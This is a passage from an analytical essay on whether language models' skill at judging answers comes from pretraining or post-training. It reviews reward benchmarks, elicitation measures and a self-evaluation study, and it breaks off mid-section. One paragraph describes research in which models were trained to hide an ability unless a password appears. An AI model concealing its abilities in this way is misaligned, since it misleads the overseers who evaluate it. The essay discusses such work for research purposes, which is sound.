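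A good answer to the objection about authors is that a prompt can change whose writing the model predicts. After the 14 conversations in Askell and colleagues' prompt, the likely continuation is a helpful assistant's response rather than the text of an average web page. Li and colleagues tested something similar with preference data from four fields. With a system prompt for academic work, the endogenous reward picked the preferred response in 76.9% of academic pairs and 52.6% of entertainment pairs. With a prompt for entertainment, it picked the preferred response in 72.1% of entertainment pairs but only 30.4% of academic ones. The reward is therefore evidently not a fixed average over all the authors in the training data. But prompting can answer the objection in general only if the model was trained on enough good authors on the subject and the prompt can single them out.

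### The results on RM-Bench

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a set of paired answers about chat, mathematics, code and safety. In its easy split, the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted. In the normal split, the styles match, and in the hard split, the worse answer has the more impressive style. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

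| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, the best trained reward model listed | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Prompt asking whether one answer is good | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Prompt asking which of two answers is better | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 61.4 |

The endogenous reward tied with the best of four trained reward models, without any training of its own. It also beat both prompts by a wide margin on average, although all three methods used the same model. Asking the model in words evidently left some of its information unused. However, the prompts were not very demanding, since they required only a "YES" or "NO" with no reasoning. On the hard split, the endogenous reward did no better than chance, and both prompts did better. On Multifaceted-Bench, which covers many different user preferences,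 its lead over the pairwise prompt was small, at 59.3% against 56.9%.

The RM-Bench comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose post-training included preference training, so the result is hard to use as evidence for pretraining. The proof covers models trained by next-token prediction alone. Preference training changes the log-probabilities that determine the endogenous reward, and by the DPO identity it shifts them toward the reward it teaches. The 70.2% score could therefore come from pretraining, preference training or both. Running the same test on the public base model, Qwen2.5-7B, would have separated the two effects.

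### Long answers and the score that was tested

Total log-probability favours short answers, and the effect can be large. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, and a 200-token answer has a higher average of −0.6. Their totals are −50 and −120. The short answer's total is higher by 70, so with α at 1 the Bradley-Terry formula makes it the better answer with near certainty. Averaging over tokens would favour the longer answer instead.

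The Anthropic researchers had met this problem and did not simply add up the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens. Askell and colleagues compared a reply's probability with and without the request, or averaged over tokens. Kadavath and colleagues also averaged when they tested whether the likelihood a model assigns to its answers reveals its mistakes, because harder programming problems need longer solutions and a sum would confound length with error.

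Li and colleagues did not use the plain total in their experiments either. According to their appendix, they multiplied each token's reward by a weight that shrinks along the answer. On RM-Bench the weight starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.93 at each later token, down to a minimum of 0.03. The tenth token therefore counts about half as much as the first, and every token from the 50th onwards counts 3% as much. They explain the weighting by saying that early tokens influence later ones, and don't mention length.

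The weights nevertheless greatly change how length affects the score. With them applied to the log-probabilities in the example, the short answer gets −13.9 and the long one −11.0, so the long answer now scores higher. The RM-Bench results fit this. An unweighted sum should tend to do badly on the easy split, where the better answer is often longer, and do better on the hard split, but the reported accuracy falls from 86.9% on the easy split to 49.4% on the hard one.

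Theorem 1 doesn't cover the weighted score. With unequal weights the V terms no longer cancel, so the comparison depends on V as well as on the probabilities of the two answers. Next-token training doesn't determine V, because adding the same constant to every logit at one position changes V there without changing any probability. The benchmark result is for the weighted score, so it cannot confirm the theorem.

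Li and colleagues did use a model without preference training in one of their experiments. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with its own endogenous reward as the only feedback. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains on all five. They had predicted an improvement based on a second theorem, which bounds how far a model falls short of the experts. The bound grows with the square of the answer's length for plain imitation, because one bad token leads to unfamiliar text and further errors, but only in proportion to length for reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward.

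Each token's weight in the reward was 0.95 times the one before, with no minimum, so the first 50 tokens carried over 92% of the total weight in solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. Such a reward can hardly depend on whether the final result is right, and is more likely to favour solutions that begin in a familiar way. The sample that Li and colleagues print is consistent with this, since the model drifted into Python code and never reached a solution before training, but wrote a short conventional derivation afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence that the base model could recognise correct solutions and learned from its own judgments of them.

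The theory supports the same conclusion. Since the unweighted reward is log-probability, the model's most probable answer already maximises it. Li and colleagues show that a second round of training would bring no further gain, and warn that a model rewarding itself may amplify biases from its training data.

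## The case that post-training teaches a model to use judgement it already has

Anthropic's early base models could often tell a good answer from a bad one, but they usually needed help in the prompt, such as 14 invented conversations or 20 worked examples. A modern instruct model gives a usable judgement after one plain request. On the middle view, this difference arises because a model learns what makes an answer good from its pretraining text, and post-training teaches it to use that knowledge when a prompt calls for a judgement.

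### Knowledge, application and the default standard

The view makes claims about three things that are easily confused. The first is knowledge of quality, meaning that good and bad answers produce different internal states in the model, whether or not its output reflects the difference. The second is the ability to apply a stated criterion. A model with this ability judges answers on clarity when the prompt specifies clarity, and may reach the opposite verdict when the prompt specifies accuracy. The third is the default standard, which determines the model's verdict when the prompt uses the word "better" without defining it.

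On this view, knowledge comes from pretraining, while post-training supplies the application and the default standard. It predicts the following:

| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning only | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of quality | Present, and visible in likelihoods or internal states | About the same | About the same |
| Applying a stated criterion | Poor on a plain request, better with worked examples | Much better | Little further change |
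| Default standard | Varies with the kind of text the prompt resembles | That of the people who wrote or chose the demonstrations | Moves towards the raters' standard where it differs from the demonstrations |

If the ability to judge quality came from preference training, the largest improvement would be in the last column. If it came entirely from pretraining, a good enough prompt would let the base model match the others on knowledge and application.

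Supervised fine-tuning partly teaches a model how to format its answer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares several orders of training, all of which begin with supervised fine-tuning because the model first has to learn to put an option number where the answer belongs. A base model that hasn't learned this can fail a judging test even if it can distinguish the better answer from the worse one. *FairJudge* (2026) also attributes the core of its judge's ability to supervised fine-tuning, but that model was trained on judging data, so ordinary chat training might not have the same effect.

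*Value Drifts* (2025) gives some evidence on the standard a model judges by default. It follows a model's stances through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning set those stances, and preference training on widely used datasets barely moved them, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values. Preference training did override the earlier stage when the pairs were built to have a wide gap in values. These are stances in the model's own answers, though, and a model might judge other answers by a different standard.

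### The claim that alignment is mostly style and format

The middle view comes from a broader claim about post-training, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. In *LIMA*, they proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for the training that follows) teaches it which format to use with users.

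"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests how much a model needs to learn after pretraining by fine-tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA's training data contained no dialogues, yet 45% of its replies in live conversations were rated excellent. Adding 30 dialogues to the data raised this to 76%, and 30 examples seem far too few to teach conversation from scratch.

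This evidence concerns writing answers rather than judging them. Human judgements also shaped LIMA's training data. Zhou and colleagues took examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, using only the top answer to each question, and only if users had given it a score of at least 10. The model learned from answers that people had preferred, although it never saw the comparisons. LIMA's success therefore can't show whether the 1,000 examples taught only a format or also a standard of quality.

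Later work found that the hypothesis fits style much better than reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of examples and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more data. Checking a solution also takes reasoning, so if post-training improves a model's mathematics, it probably improves its knowledge of which mathematical answers are right. The middle view has to allow for that.

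One of their side results shows why it helps to separate what a model knows from the standard it applies by default. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%. GPT-4o can solve such problems easily, so it almost certainly knew enough to spot the errors, but it seems to have judged by a standard that favours a chatbot's style.

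Lambert defends a modified version of the hypothesis in the Interconnects newsletter post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Lambert agrees that post-training mainly extracts and amplifies behaviour latent in the base model, but rejects the word "superficial" because a base model can learn long chains of reasoning from a few thousand reinforcement learning problems.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the disagreement to vague terms and propose a measurement instead. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score:

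C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ the target score and θ the model's weights, which don't count towards the length. P is a program that may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the length of the shortest program the researchers find is an upper limit.

Some of these programs were tiny. One of 4,358 bits (about 545 characters of plain text) raised the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without help, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score, 67.6%. A randomly initialised copy of the same network scored at most 1.1%, so the ability depends on pretraining. After post-training, programs longer than about one kilobyte made hardly any difference.

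The middle view predicts this pattern for judging, with pretraining making good performance possible and post-training making it easy to get. But post-training may also have taught these models some mathematics, since its data included the GSM8K training set and the best achievable score rose too, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 3B.

### Base and instruct models as judges of the same texts

Unlike those experiments, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges, as part of a study of how much of people's taste can be captured in written criteria. It compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on three tasks: predicting whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, whether a US agency responded to a public comment on a proposed rule, and whether readers upvoted a short story.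 For each task, the models scored texts on 24 written criteria, and a statistical model combined the scores into a prediction.

To check that a model was judging at all, the researchers mixed in 30 real texts and 30 scrambled ones, each made by shuffling the words of two real texts together. A working judge should score the real texts higher. The measure is AUC, which here is the chance that a random real text outscores a random scrambled one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the researchers required 0.80. They also used AUC for the predictions, as the chance that a text with the positive outcome ranks above one without it. These are the results for Gemma:

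| | Papers | Public comments | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, real against scrambled | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Instruct, real against scrambled | 0.999 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Base, predicting the outcome | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Instruct, predicting the outcome | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The base model failed the check in all three tasks. The instruct model passed in all three, though only just for public comments.

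Post-training may have taught Gemma how to score a text against a criterion, and it may also have taught it more about research papers, regulations and fiction. Either would improve the predictions, so Spangher and colleagues don't read the lower half of the table as the effect of post-training on judgement. They conclude that no comparison of base and instruct models at these sizes can separate judging skill from knowledge of the field, because the base model doesn't work as a judge.

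The base model may still have some ability to judge quality, despite the failed check. Its scores didn't separate real public comments from scrambled ones, but they predicted better than chance which comments got a response. Scrambling a comment keeps its vocabulary, so the scores may have depended more on word choice than on argument.

Llama's results depended a lot on how the researchers extracted the models' scores. When the models wrote out their scores, the base model passed the check on papers and stories and narrowly missed it on comments, at 0.78. But it wrote only 0 or 10, and the instruct model gave the same score in 67% to 95% of cases, depending on the task. When the researchers later used first-token probabilities instead, the AUC for story upvotes rose from 0.56 to 0.60 for the base model and from 0.54 to 0.60 for the instruct model. Written scores had therefore missed some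 of what the base model had picked up from the stories, which fits the middle view, but the similar gain for the instruct model doesn't fit that view.

Rewriting the criteria separately for each judge helped only a little, raising the Gemma models' results by at most 0.01 and the Llama models' by up to 0.04. The instruct versions stayed ahead by 0.05 to 0.10, except on stories with Llama, where there was no difference. However, the rewriting improved the instructions without adding worked examples, which have fixed base models' poor results in other experiments.

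Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model through supervised fine-tuning to DPO. Their results fit the view less well. Every version, including the base models, passed a competence check when asked which of two stories was better. A small base model can evidently compare two stories, even though Gemma's larger base model couldn't reliably score single ones. The view also predicts that post-training makes a model better at applying a stated criterion, but after training these models could no longer reliably answer which story was "more creative".

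Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but it hardly changed their default preference for predictable stories, which didn't rise by even one percentage point. This is a narrow test on one kind of writing, but it counts against the idea that post-training determines every aspect of a judge's taste.

### What would refute the view

The most serious objection is that the view fits any result. Its supporters can say that a base model that judges well already had the knowledge, that one that judges badly had the knowledge but couldn't apply it, and that any improvement from training came from learning to apply it. Lambert concedes in Interconnects that it is hard to know when skills are entirely new, and adds that "it is often safer to assume the model has seen them at pretraining". That may be a sensible working rule for an engineer, but it assumes that the ability came from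 pretraining, which is the point in dispute.

Measuring how much help a model needs doesn't by itself show whether that help teaches or elicits, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled limit on how long a program can be before it teaches. SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of its own weights, to reach its best GSM8K score as a base model, so the program could have replaced the model. The answer also depends on the definition of superficial knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) limits it to what a model gains from retraining its output layer, and by that measure mathematical reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the output layer gives neither short programs nor high scores.

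Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line at what the base model can produce in practice with a limited number of attempts. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is creation. This works well for mathematics. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave models 20 attempts at each GSM8K problem, and without worked examples the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8%, almost 33 points more than the instruct version. (The two versions used different sampling methods, so the gap isn't purely an effect of training.)

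Judging needs a different test because a verdict has only two possible values. A coin tossed 20 times will almost certainly land on the right answer at least once. The test should therefore be whether a base model can reach high accuracy over many pairs, with one fixed prompt and one verdict per pair.

Experiments could show that this view is wrong, provided researchers fix the prompt, the amount of help and the method of reading verdicts in advance. The view holds that post-training teaches a model to apply its judgement. That would be wrong if a base model given a few worked examples followed stated criteria as accurately as its instruct version, even when the criterion changed between requests. The claim that the model already has the knowledge would be wrong if the same simple readout of internal states separated good answers from bad ones after post-training but not before. If preference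 training greatly improved a model that already followed instructions well, comparisons would teach more than the view allows. The claim that post-training sets the model's default standard would be wrong if two copies of a base model learned from demonstrators with opposite tastes and still picked the same answers as better.

These tests need models that differ in only one stage of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* has a suitable design, with five versions of each model that all start with supervised fine-tuning. One gets no further training, one then gets DPO, one gets GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), and the other two get both, in opposite orders.

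## How to tell eliciting an ability from teaching it

Supporters of the three views can disagree about the same result because they don't agree on what counts as elicitation. Suppose a base model judges quality badly when simply asked, but well after 500 labelled examples. The examples may have taught it to judge, or they may only have shown it what the researcher wanted. Researchers use "elicitation" for everything from a one-line prompt to training on thousands of labels, so it helps to rank these interventions by how much information they give the model.

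### From a plain request to 30,000 labels

| Intervention | What it tells the model about which answers are good |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Only what the wording of the request conveys |
| Examples with random labels | Nothing, though they show the format and the kind of material |
| Examples with true labels | On average, at most one bit per yes-or-no label |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own labels | Nothing from outside, but the weights change |
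| Fine-tuning on a few hundred true labels | At most a few hundred bits |
| Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of true labels | Up to tens of thousands of bits |

The order is approximate. Fine-tuning a model on its own labels adds less outside information than giving it a few correct labels, but it can change the model more than a prompt does.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used the first three interventions as steps in one experiment on Llama 3.1, with true labels as the ceiling. Random labels make a good control because they can show a model that it should answer "Yes" or "No" about solutions to mathematics problems, but not which solutions are right. Any gain must therefore come from something the model already had. That gain can be large. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised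 techniques*, a post by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports that random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a zero-shot prompt and many true-labelled examples.

A model can also produce its own labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) starts with about eight randomly labelled items and adds labels one at a time. The base model predicts each new label from all the others, and the algorithm repairs contradictions, such as A beating B while B beats A. The algorithm keeps the new set if the model can now predict each label better from the rest, and sometimes keeps a worse set so that the search doesn't get stuck. Base models fine-tuned on the finished labels recognised true statements and correct mathematics as well as models fine-tuned on ground-truth labels.

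Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method had to fail. They preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. Nothing in the model could reveal this private rule, and the method did no better than guessing.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) compares a model's own labels with true ones more cleanly, because Llama 3.1 70B was given the same worked examples each time with only the source of the labels changed. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions that the model has to answer as people from a given country would, it scored 71.7% with its own labels and 71.2% with true ones. Another set of labels, as accurate as the model's own but less consistent with each other, worked less well. The examples evidently helped more by pointing to one consistent standard than by supplying correct answers.

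True labels raise accuracy more than the model's own labels when there are enough of them. Shrivastava and colleagues found this advantage with about 30,000 training items, compared with about 2,000 in Wen and colleagues' study, and they conclude that large fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of label is a useful estimate of how much a training run teaches, but probably an overestimate, because a model's own labels can follow the wrong standard. Canavan and colleagues found that most methods picked up a statement's political leaning more readily than its factual accuracy, even when the prompt specified accuracy.

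A failed prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the models had it. Without the password, few-shot prompting worked moderately well, and fine-tuning worked best. A deliberately hidden ability may be harder to elicit than one that a base model doesn't display, but the experiment shows that some abilities can be elicited only with training.

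### Counting the bits that training adds

The usual argument for elicitation is that a little data was enough, but it is hard to decide what to count. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts changed weights, and reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures information instead.

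They start from the fact that a label tells a model more if the model didn't expect it. A label to which the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a label at 50% carries one bit and a label at 90% carries 0.15. Add up these amounts over the training set, taking each label just before the model trains on it. Then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost the finished model:

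EDL = (sum of the label costs during training) − n · (average cost of a new label after training)

EDL stands for excess description length, and n is the number of training labels. The remainder is the information that the model absorbed and can use on new cases.

Two models might both start by guessing, at one bit per label, and both reach 0.4 bits per label by the end of 1,000 labels. The first drops to 0.4 after ten labels, so its total is 10 + 990 × 0.4 = 406 bits. Labeling all 1,000 at the final rate would take 400 bits, so its EDL is 406 − 400 = 6 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 0.7 bits per label, so its total is 700 bits and its EDL is 300. Their accuracy before and after may be identical, even though the first model needed only a hint while the second had to learn.

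Random labels give an EDL of about zero because they don't help with new cases. A single well-chosen example can be worth several bits. If there are 16 possible rules and only one predicts the example's label, that label identifies the rule and so provides four bits. This is why a few examples can bring out an ability without teaching it. The right reply to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of reply the task requires.

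Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall as the dataset grows when training elicits an ability, and to rise at first when training teaches one. Learning the output format can cause an early jump that resembles a gain in ability, so they advise scoring only the answer tokens. In *Bits That Count*, a companion study covering arithmetic, reading comprehension, instruction following and other tasks, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching and sometimes needed only one example. Neither study covers judging, and the method so far applies only to supervised fine-tuning. It would need further work to cover preference training.

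### A base model that predicts its own scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that the ability to judge quality only needs to be elicited. In the experiment, the base model Qwen3-4B-Base answers an open-ended question and then predicts the scores GPT-5.4 will give its answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each as a whole number from 0 to 9. These five attributes come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 21,362 answers rated by humans.

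Zhang and colleagues measure the agreement between predicted and actual scores by

calibration = (1 − error/9)²

where the error is the average difference over the five scores. In one of their examples, the model wrongly calls the AK-47 a bullpup rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. It predicts 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, and GPT-5.4 gives 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The average error is 3.4 points, so the calibration is 0.39.

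The untrained model had a scoring guide and a few worked examples in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues then trained it in 15 cycles of two phases each:

- In the reinforcement learning phase, the model writes answers and predictions. GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence make up 70% of the reward, and calibration the other 30%. An answer without a properly formatted prediction gets −1.
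- In the distillation phase, the judge's actual scores replace the model's predictions, and the model trains on these five numbers only. The training examples are drawn evenly from low, middle and high scores.

They compared the result with a model that had only the reinforcement learning, on about 5,000 questions instead of 160.

| Calibration | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Both phases |
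|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, WildBench | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Qwen's answers also improved slightly, and Llama's improved a great deal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could already evaluate itself and that training only brought this out. They base this on the scores before training and the small number of questions.

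### What a constant guess would score

A calibration of 0.63 corresponds to an average error of about 1.9 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Whether that is good depends on how large a judge's average error would be without reading the answers.

A program that always wrote 6, 6, 7, 3 and 4 would have a calibration of at least 0.63. These numbers are the average human ratings in HelpSteer2, doubled and rounded, because GPT-5.4's instructions describe its scale as the human 0-to-4 scale doubled. The human ratings have standard deviations of 1.27, 1.27, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.76, which average 1.86 after doubling. The average distance from the mean can't exceed the standard deviation, and rounding adds about 0.02 to this limit, so the program would be off by at most 1.88 points on average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, its error would be about 1.5 points and its calibration about 0.70.

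So a program that never reads an answer could probably match the untrained model. This is an estimate, because the standard deviations describe people's ratings of other models' answers, and GPT-5.4's scores for Qwen's answers may be more or less spread out. Zhang and colleagues could easily compute the real baseline from the scores they collected, but they compare the model only with random guessing.

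Random guessing would get a calibration of just over 0.52 if every true score were 4 or 5, because random digits miss those scores by 2.5 points on average. They miss higher and lower scores by more, so chance on Arena-Hard and WildBench must be below 0.52. How far below depends on the spread of GPT-5.4's scores, and the untrained model's 0.52 and 0.50 may not be far above chance.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a simpler reward would let the model collect most of the reward during training by always predicting scores near the judge's average. They say that squaring puts more pressure on large errors. But under their formula, a one-point error lowers the reward by 0.21 and a four-point error lowers it by 0.69, only 3.3 times as much. Without squaring, the four-point error would lower it by four times as much as the one-point error, so squaring makes large errors matter less relative to small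 ones.

Some of their other results also look as if the untrained model was guessing the same scores each time. It predicted middling scores better than very high or low ones. It also gave itself scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2 in both of the conversations they print, which were on unrelated questions. They chose these conversations to illustrate overconfidence, so the two may not be typical.

The trained model probably does more than guess a typical score. For a mediocre answer about flashcard software, it predicted 5, 5, 7, 4 and 6, close to GPT-5.4's 5, 4, 8, 3 and 7. An ablation (a rerun with one component removed) also suggests this. When the distillation examples were drawn at random, most had middling scores, which should have been ideal for learning a typical score, but calibration on HelpSteer2 was 0.71 instead of 0.73. Training seems to have given the model some ability to tell its better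 answers from its worse ones, or improved an ability it already had, but the study doesn't establish how much it had before.

### How many labels are in 160 examples

The 160 examples are questions. In each of the 15 cycles, the model wrote eight new answers to every question, and GPT-5.4 gave each answer five scores. That makes up to 96,000 scores for 19,200 answers, though slightly fewer in practice because badly formatted answers got no score. The five scores overlap a good deal, since human ratings of helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.94, but this is still far more supervision than "160 examples" suggests.

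The distillation phase used up to 400 answers per cycle, or 6,000 in total. The 30,000 scores for those answers take up about 100,000 bits uncompressed. For comparison, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a 3,992-bit program to raise the base model Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. The comparison is rough because their program was compressed and the scores are not, but it places the self-evaluation study near the bottom of the table of interventions, among those that could well teach an ability.

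Zhang and colleagues say that their method needs about 31 times less data than reinforcement learning alone. This is correct if we count distinct questions. If we count passes, the ratio is about four, since the model trained with reinforcement learning alone made roughly 10,000. The two-phase model matched that model's final scores after only 800 passes, but by then GPT-5.4 had scored up to 6,400 of the two-phase model's answers, and the two-phase model kept improving afterwards. An ability that only needed a hint should have levelled off much sooner.

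Human judgements also informed the judge, GPT-5.4. When human-rated answers to the same question were available, it was given those answers and their ratings as a guide to the scale.

### Agreement with other judges

Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the answers. The trained model's predictions matched these judges' scores better too, although neither judge was used in training. On HelpSteer2, calibration rose from 0.59 to 0.67 with Claude as judge and from 0.65 to 0.71 with Gemini. The same ordering held for Llama.

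This makes it unlikely that the model just learned GPT-5.4's peculiarities. But it is only weak evidence that the ability came from pretraining, because strong judges agree considerably, so a model that learned from scratch to predict one of them would also predict the others. Even if the model only got better at guessing the typical score, that improvement would carry over to judges that use similar scales. All three judges are also language models, so the result doesn't show that the model agrees with people.

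Another argument for elicitation is that the right output was already among the model's likely ones. Before training, Qwen's five most probable digits included GPT-5.4's score 77% of the time on HelpSteer2, against 50% for five random digits. But a model could also beat 50% easily by always favoring the same digits. Human coherence ratings average 3.6 out of 4, or 7.3 after doubling, so a model whose five most probable digits were always 5 to 9 would rarely miss the right coherence score.

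Li and Liu's test of what the base model can reach doesn't help here, just as it didn't with two-way verdicts, because the model can already produce all ten digits. But their analysis shows why a large improvement doesn't prove that training taught the ability. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 2% and its favourite wrong digit 50%. Under reinforcement learning with a penalty constant β of 0.1, the right digit becomes as likely as the wrong one once its reward is higher by 0.1 × ln 25, or 0.32. So neither a small dataset nor a large gain settles the question. A better test would be whether the untrained model's predictions rise and fall with the judge's scores, which they couldn't do if the model always guessed the same digit.

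### Judging one's own answers

Predicting a judge's scores for one's own answers is a different task from judging other models' answers. It can be easier, because the question alone can help predict the score. A model may have learned that its answers to hard programming questions usually score badly, and predict a low score without finding any fault in the answer. To rule this out, researchers would need another baseline, a prediction made before the model has written anything.

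Evaluating its own output can also be harder for a model than evaluating another model's. A model that has wrongly learned that the AK-47 is a bullpup rifle will write this and then miss the error when it checks its answer. The same model might easily spot another model's mistake on a subject it handles better. How well a model evaluates its own output therefore doesn't show how well it judges the output of others.

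HelpSteer2 would allow a direct test because it has two human-rated answers to each question, written by other models or by people. Zhang and colleagues could give these answers to the untrained and the trained Qwen and check which answer in each pair gets the higher score. A model that gave every answer the same score would produce only ties, and the question's difficulty would not affect the comparison because both answers respond to the same question.

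### Instruction data in pretraining

Experiments on base models also depend on the assumption that the pretraining data contains little or none of the material used in post-training. This was reasonable for the models that Anthropic tested in 2021 but is much less safe for the base models of 2025 and 2026.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between ordinary pretraining and post-training, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The objective is usually still next-token prediction, so a model released after this stage can still be called a base model. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of published recipes, reports that question-and-answer and instruction data are increasingly common at this stage. It includes instructions paired with responses and "alignment-tuning corpora" in this category. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) also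 lists question-and-answer pairs and instruction data as typical ingredients, with Stack Exchange forums among the sources.

Mid-training can use a very large amount of data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes coding models, including Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5, that were mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of models working through tasks with tools.

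The evidence is strong for instructions but weaker for preferences. Neither survey establishes how much of the material compares two answers or judges them. Instruction data alone would still matter, because it can teach a model to follow a request to judge, and on the middle view that is what post-training contributes. Stack Exchange answers can also convey human preferences if developers select them by users' votes, as LIMA's developers did.

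A more specific problem with the self-evaluation study may be that Qwen3 was pretrained on the HelpSteer2 ratings. The dataset has been public since June 2024 under a licence that permits commercial use, and Qwen3 came out in 2025. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, before the dataset, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Untrained, Llama reached a calibration of only 0.50 on HelpSteer2, compared with Qwen's 0.63. Pretraining on the ratings would explain this gap, but the gap doesn't prove it happened, because the two models differ in many other ways.

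Earlier training can turn what would have been teaching into elicitation. Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment in which models that were first taught multiplication needed 10 to 100 times less information for a related task than models that weren't. Similarly, a base model that saw thousands of verdicts in mid-training might need only a few examples to become a good judge. A researcher would be right to call that last step elicitation, but the model would have learned to judge from the verdicts, not from ordinary web text.

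The best way around the problem is to use models whose developers publish their training data and intermediate versions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this for mathematics, translation and instruction following. In most of their experiments, the "base model" was SmolLM3 or Olmo 3 at the end of the first pretraining stage. The same approach would work for judging if researchers gave a model the same test before and after mid-training. If accuracy rose sharply between the two versions, much of the ability that proponents of the pretraining view attribute to ordinary text would instead come from the later data.

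## How well base models judge when they are only prompted

The direct tests of base models as judges use finished models, so their results reflect any instructions or verdicts those models saw in mid-training. They still show how often a model with no post-training picks the better of two responses when it gets only a prompt. Accuracy ranges from below chance to 98%. Model size explains part of this range, as do the prompt, the way researchers collect the verdict, and how much the two responses differ.

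### Pairs with a known number of faults

Li and colleagues built the benchmark RuDE (Rubric-based Discriminative Evaluation) to forecast how well a base model will do after post-training. It has 28,683 pairs of responses, and they ran it on 16 base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

Each pair starts from a request with a rubric. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a response, GPT-4.1 checks it against every criterion, and Gemini revises the response until it meets them all. Gemini then writes a second response of about the same length that breaks one or more chosen criteria and meets the rest. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 pairs by hand and agreed with 92% of the labels.

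The number of broken criteria sets the difficulty. The three columns below show accuracy for one, three and five broken criteria, or one, two and three in creative writing. Each cell gives the average for the 16 base models, followed in brackets by the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model overall.

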